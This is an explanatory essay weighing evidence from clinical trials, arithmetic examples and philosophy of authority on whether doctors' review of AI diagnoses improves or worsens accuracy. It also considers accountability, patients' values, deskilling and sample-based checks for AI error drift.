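The American Medical Association (AMA) holds that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, Whyte also objected to the paper's evidence because some of the studies were only simulations, some lacked the blinding that medical researchers expect, and some contradicted the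 paper's conclusions.

The dispute soon became political. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that doctors objected when the US health secretary said AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

### When a doctor's corrections stop helping

Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if an AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Write $a$ for the AI's accuracy, $c$ for the share of its wrong answers that the doctor puts right, and $w$ for the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. The doctor's effect on accuracy is

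$$(1-a)c-aw,$$

which is positive only when $a<c/(c+w)$.

Suppose a doctor corrects 40 per cent of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right answers. If the AI is 80 per cent accurate, then in 1,000 cases the doctor corrects 80 answers and wrongly changes 40. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate, the same doctor corrects 20 and wrongly changes about 48. The doctor adds more errors than they correct once the AI's accuracy passes about 89 per cent.

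But doctors could become more selective about overriding the AI as it improves. A doctor who changed only 0.5 per cent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, and still caught 40 per cent of its mistakes, would help until the AI's accuracy reached 98.8 per cent. At Emanuel's figure of 99.9 per cent, a doctor who caught the same share of mistakes would help only by spoiling fewer than about one right answer in 2,500. Emanuel's conclusion therefore depends on doctors failing to become more selective, as well as on the AI's accuracy. Most of the clinicians and judges in earlier studies were not selective enough.

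### Trials of doctors with language models

The best-known trial is out of date, because it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. All could use their usual reference works, and graders marked their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone averaged 90 per cent, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT-4 Beat Doctors at Diagnosing Illness, Study Finds*.

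Some doctors held on to their own diagnoses, but many used the chatbot like a search engine, asking it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case, so they never saw the answer that scored 90 per cent. For these doctors, the trial measured skill at using a chatbot more than willingness to defer.

A later trial made sure that doctors saw the AI's full opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians and a customised GPT assess each case independently. The AI then wrote a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed.

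| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot available, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| AI gives its opinion first, 2025 | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| AI gives its opinion second, 2025 | 75% | 82% | 90% |

Better design closed much of the gap between the assisted doctors and the AI. The difference that remained in the 2025 trial was not statistically significant, but there was also no sign that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone. Both results fit the argument in JAMA, in that an AI much better than the doctors improves their diagnoses, but their input doesn't improve the AI's.

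### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In those trials, the doctors and the AI received each case with the important facts already selected. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator has to find them itself. Its developers published the first results in 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed in October 2026.

They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI begins with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. A separate language model holds the full case and releases a finding only on request. The Orchestrator makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests, and the others look for contrary evidence, watch the cost and check for mistakes.

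On 56 of the cases, 21 general doctors reached the right diagnosis about 20 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $2,963 a case. The Orchestrator was right in about 80 per cent of cases, at $2,396 a case. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model was right in 79 per cent, but at $7,850 a case. The panel therefore helped mainly by making the AI order fewer tests.

The doctors couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as most would expect to in practice. No specialists took part, although a general doctor would normally refer a baffling patient to one. The journal chooses cases because they are unusual, and every patient in them is ill, so the exercise can't show how often the AI would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold.

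No doctor used the Orchestrator either, so the study compared an AI with doctors working without one. The result supports the claim that AI is better at hard diagnostic puzzles, but it provides no evidence that a doctor's involvement makes the AI worse.

### From written cases to patients

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI can get the facts from a patient. Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, on 159 scenarios in which actors played patients and typed their answers. Specialist doctors who compared the conversations rated AMIE's questioning about the main complaint favourably in 97 per cent of cases, and that of primary-care doctors in 50 per cent. For questioning about family history, the figures were 50 and 21 per cent. The study was double-blind, so Whyte's point about blinding doesn't apply, but his point about simulation does. The primary-care doctors were also limited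 to text chat, which most of them were not used to using with patients.

An Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026) had a very different result. About 1,300 members of the public received written medical scenarios and tried to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of the scenarios, but people using the same models identified one in only 35 per cent. *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026) compares this result with a drug that works in a test tube but not in a patient. *AI in primary care* (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots aren't yet ready to replace doctors.

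Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the participants were describing someone else's illness. In one scenario, a participant described the worst headache of the patient's life as a "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would be unlikely to make. The criticism is fair, but AMIE's patients were actors, who were also describing someone else's illness. A more likely reason for the difference is that AMIE was built to interview patients, while the Oxford participants had to decide what to tell a general chatbot.

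Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence comes from 461 real online visits, which Zeltzer and colleagues analysed in 2025. An AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor then saw the patient and made the decision. Expert doctors later rated 77 per cent of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the treating doctors' decisions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler conclude that the treating doctors did worse even with the AI's help.

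The study can't establish that, because nobody recorded whether the doctors looked at the AI's recommendations. If they didn't, the study compared the AI with unaided doctors. The experts also knew which recommendations came from the AI. And the study included only visits in which the AI was confident enough to recommend something, so it supports letting an AI handle selected cases more than letting it handle all of them. Even among these visits, the doctor's decision was better in 11 per cent and the AI's in 21 per cent, so using both could produce better decisions than using either alone, if anyone could tell which to follow in each case.

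Another study of real patients had encouraging results for AI assistance. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose AI software warned them of possible mistakes made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the software. The study didn't test the AI alone.

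In 2026 a Harvard-led team tested OpenAI's o1-preview partly on the records of real emergency patients. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that the model matched or surpassed well-trained doctors. But it gave second opinions at fixed points and did not treat anyone.

A correct diagnosis helps only if the right treatment follows and the patient takes it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws a similar caution from medicine's decades of work on quality improvement, where researchers have assessed what doctors do separately from how patients fare. Whyte argues in *What the AMA CEO Said About AI at the HLTH USA Conference* (Southwick, 2026) that hospitals should judge AI by patients' outcomes instead of by cost.

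### Choosing a treatment

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but several treatments may be reasonable for the same disease. A second randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested decisions made after diagnosis (described in Stanford Medicine, 2025). Ninety-two doctors decided what to do next in a set of cases, such as whether to stop a blood thinner before an operation. A panel of doctors wrote the scoring guide, which allowed for more than one acceptable answer.

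On treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored 43 per cent and doctors without it scored 36 per cent. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. The same model had scored 14 points higher than its users on diagnosis, so a large lead in diagnosis doesn't guarantee one in treatment. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and some of their gain may have come from the extra thinking time.

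AI has done well with real patients when the goal of treatment is a number. In a small 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under standard care. The assistant could check on patients every day, which no clinic does, so the faster results may have come from frequent contact rather than better judgement.

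### Who catches the AI's mistakes

A doctor's check on an AI's diagnosis is most useful when the AI is wrong, and catching the error seems to depend on medical knowledge. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues, including researchers at MIT, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary-care doctors on pictures of skin disease. Both groups had help from an AI, and some participants also saw a language model's explanation of the AI's answer.

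The explanations made members of the public more likely to accept the AI's answer, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced doctors became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and were more accurate in both situations. Both groups did worse on the cases the AI got wrong when its answer came first.

These doctors show that some people can judge an AI's advice. They don't disprove the claim that AI alone will do better, because that also depends on how many of the AI's right answers doctors reject. The result matters more for the forecast in the JAMA paper that doctors will lose skill, because a doctor who no longer knows skin disease would presumably respond to a persuasive explanation much as the public did.

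### Groups of doctors and AIs

The JAMA article compares AI alone with a doctor helped by an AI. A hospital could also collect opinions from several doctors and AIs and let a computer combine them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, the study behind the Max Planck Society's report on mixed groups. They used 2,133 written cases, over 40,000 diagnoses from doctors, and answers from five language models.

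Each doctor and model had listed possible diagnoses in order, without seeing the others' lists. One simple way to combine such lists is to give a first choice one point and a second choice half a point. Suppose one doctor lists sarcoidosis and then tuberculosis, another lists tuberculosis and then lymphoma, and an AI lists lymphoma and then tuberculosis. Tuberculosis ranks first with two points, ahead of lymphoma with 1.5 and sarcoidosis with one, although only one of the three listed it first.

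Groups of AIs did better than 85 per cent of the individual doctors, but groups that combined doctors and AIs did best, because a doctor often gave the correct diagnosis when every model missed it. As in the hybrid confirmation tree, nobody had to judge whether the AI was right.

This weakens the argument that doctors should stay out of diagnosis because they make an AI's answer worse when they review it. Human diagnoses can contain useful information even when doctors are bad at judging an AI's advice. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may make fewer errors that doctors can correct. Having several doctors diagnose each case is also expensive for routine complaints, and the researchers did not test the approach on treatment decisions or real patients.

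### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about a more general version of this question. Suppose you know that someone is more reliable than you on a subject. You could adopt their answer and set your own reasons aside, or treat their answer as one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the first policy for practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if you would better comply with the reasons that apply to you by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. Its directive then replaces some of your reasons instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her view, an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason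 *preempts*, or replaces, your other reasons.

The argument for *preemption* is about accuracy. Weighing your own reasons against an authority's answer can only help if it sometimes leads you to reject that answer. When it does, you are disagreeing with someone who is right more often than you are. This lowers your accuracy unless your judgement is better in those cases than it is in general.

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption, arguing that people who set aside all their own reasons cannot notice when an authority says something monstrous or absurd. If an abusive leader is reliable on most religious questions, a follower who defers in this way would have no grounds for resisting the leader's next instruction. Lackey prefers the view, often called the *total-evidence view*, that experts are advisers whose word counts as evidence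 alongside everything else a person knows.

An invented example shows when each policy does better. A doctor and an AI answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. For ten of them, the doctor has a test result that the AI never received. On those ten, the AI gets four right and the doctor gets nine. On the other 90, the AI gets 84 right and the doctor gets 60.

| Policy | 90 ordinary cases | 10 cases with the extra result | Total |
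|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides alone | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| Always follow the AI | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Override only with the extra result | 84 | 9 | 93 |
| Also override 8 ordinary cases, 2 of them rightly | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Also override 20 ordinary cases, 5 of them rightly | 74 | 9 | 83 |

Good weighing gets five more cases right than preemption. An ideal weigher can never do worse than someone who always follows the AI, because the weigher can choose to give their own reasons no weight. But about ten ordinary overrides erase the advantage if only one in four is right. Whether preemption is more accurate therefore depends on how well people weigh evidence, which experiments can test. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists weighed it so badly that they gained nothing on average from the AI's predictions.

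Defenders of preemption can also accept the override in the ten special cases. On Raz's account, an authority replaces only the reasons that it was supposed to take into account, and the AI never had the test result. Raz also distinguishes *clear* mistakes from *great* ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, exactly one of which is not a whole number, and announces a whole number, the sum is clearly wrong even though the error may be tiny, and you can see this without redoing the sum. An authority's answer could lose its force when it is clearly mistaken, without this permitting you to recheck every answer it gives.

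This answer makes the two views similar in practice. A doctor who held either view would reject an AI's report that a man with no uterus is pregnant, and would usually accept its reading of an ambiguous scan. The views still differ when the doctor has looked at the same scan as the AI and feels fairly sure that the AI is wrong. Under preemption, the doctor should set that feeling aside, whereas on the total-evidence view it is evidence, and its weight depends on the doctor's record in such cases.

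### Whether an AI can be an authority

Zagzebski's authorities are people with beliefs, and a language model may have no beliefs. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that accuracy doesn't make an AI an expert, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities. They think a person who has learned to use an AI well can form a joint agent with it, and that this joint agent can be both an expert and an authority.

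This objection does not defeat the accuracy argument for preemption. The argument requires only that the source be right more often than you are, so it would also apply to Meehl's actuarial tables, which have no understanding. Understanding matters for other purposes, such as explaining a diagnosis or recognising that a case is unlike any before it.

A second paper, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), considers the reliability of the whole process rather than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán draw on *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis directly, but can ask whether the process behind it is reliable. They argue that past complementarity is evidence that a particular way of combining a person and an AI is reliable for a particular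 task. They also consider other signs of reliability, such as whether the team follows accepted professional standards.

However, complementarity alone is weak evidence that a pair is reliable, because it shows only that the pair is more accurate than either member. A pair that is right 55 per cent of the time shows complementarity if each member alone is right 50 per cent of the time, but nobody should trust its diagnoses. A pair that is right 95 per cent of the time is reliable even if the AI alone would have been right 96 per cent of the time. The paper's approach does explain why a small loss of accuracy need not decide whether doctors should leave diagnosis to AI, since the patient needs a process that is reliable enough and may have reasons to prefer a slightly less accurate one.

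### Accountability

The AMA gives several such reasons in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in the same week as much of the debate over the JAMA article. One is that patients rely on doctors for accountability that technology can't provide. A doctor can lose a licence, be sued, and explain a decision to a grieving family.

As epocrates points out, American insurers currently have no payment category for care without a clinician, and regulations and liability rules assume human supervision. Emanuel concedes that the payment, regulation and liability rules are not ready for the proposal, and adds that people forgive a death caused by a human more easily than one caused by a machine.

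But someone can be accountable for a decision without making it. A hospital is responsible for a faulty ventilator, and a court could hold the hospital or the AI's developer responsible for a faulty diagnosis. Owens reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has begun to consider evaluating medical AI in a similar way to doctors. A doctor who signs diagnoses they can't usefully check takes the blame without having much control. Accountability is therefore a good reason not to deploy autonomous AI until it is legally clear who is responsible for its errors, but a weaker reason to let doctors overrule it once that is settled.

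### Patients' values

Two people with the same slow-growing cancer may reasonably choose differently. One may accept the side effects of surgery for a slightly better chance of survival, while the other may prefer to wait. Diagnostic scores don't measure whether the choice suited the patient. The AMA's framework makes doctors responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

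In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls seeing a woman with abdominal pain while in medical school and correctly suspecting irritable bowel syndrome. The supervising doctor asked the same questions, saw that the woman was looking at the floor, and asked what was worrying her. The woman said her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. This didn't alter the likely diagnosis, but it changed the conversation, including the discussion of future screening.

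The doctor and writer Robert Wachter makes a similar argument by comparing doctors to a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover too late that he did more than open the door. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million Americans a year. That figure measures how much diagnosis could improve, but not how many of those errors an AI would avoid.

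Prasad's better reply is that comfort and conversation don't have to come from the person who makes the diagnosis. A nurse whom patients trust could discuss an AI's findings with them, perhaps for longer than a specialist would. An AI may also ask about a sister's cancer more consistently than doctors do, as AMIE did with family history, though a text chatbot can't see where a patient is looking. Patients' values are a strong reason to involve a person in choosing treatment, but not a reason for that person to change the AI's diagnosis.

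### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of *deskilling*, the loss of ability through disuse, comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using an AI to spot polyps. In examinations done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

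The study had no comparison group that never used the AI, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the six-point drop. It also covered only a few months, and nobody knows whether the drop would continue, level off or reverse with practice. The drop is still a warning, because these doctors had each done thousands of colonoscopies before they used the AI.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner quotes, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The review *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues that AI will strengthen human expertise, but most of its evidence shows that doctors do better while the AI is helping, and they could still be getting worse at working without it. The results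 for novices in *Tool and Trainer?* are better evidence that people can learn from working with an AI.

Some loss may be worth accepting. Suppose an AI is available for 95 per cent of examinations and raises detection by four percentage points, while detection falls by six points in the other 5 per cent. Average detection still rises by 3.5 points. The loss matters much more in a long power cut or cyberattack, and Emanuel agrees that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI then. A hospital could have a smaller number of doctors regularly practise working without AI, much as airlines make pilots rehearse failures in simulators.

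The JAMA article cites deskilling as a reason for AI autonomy, since less skilled doctors will have less to add, while the AMA cites it as a reason to preserve doctors' independent expertise. Each conclusion follows from its own assumption about whether doctors will still need to intervene.

### Detecting new failures

An AI that has been accurate in the past may become less accurate after a software update, the arrival of a new disease or a change in the patients it sees. According to Medical Economics, language models still behave unpredictably in some adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make them fail. A doctor who looks at every case might notice that something has changed, as the hotline workers may have done when the child-welfare tool misread families' records.

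Defenders of autonomous AI can reply that checking a random sample of cases, the same safeguard as for selective automation, would reveal this too. But the sample has to be large. Suppose an AI's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and doctors check 100 cases a month. They should expect four errors a month instead of two, but they would find at least four in about one month in seven even if the rate had stayed at 2 per cent. Over 1,200 cases, they should expect 48 errors instead of 24, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A large hospital network could check that many cases in a week, while a single clinic might take a year, with patients exposed to the higher error rate in the meantime.

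The checks also work only if the doctors can still make the diagnosis themselves. If they see the AI's answer first, they may miss what it missed, as both groups did in the skin-disease experiment. Diagnosing the sampled cases before seeing the AI's answer would make the doctors' check more independent and give them some of the practice they'd otherwise lose.
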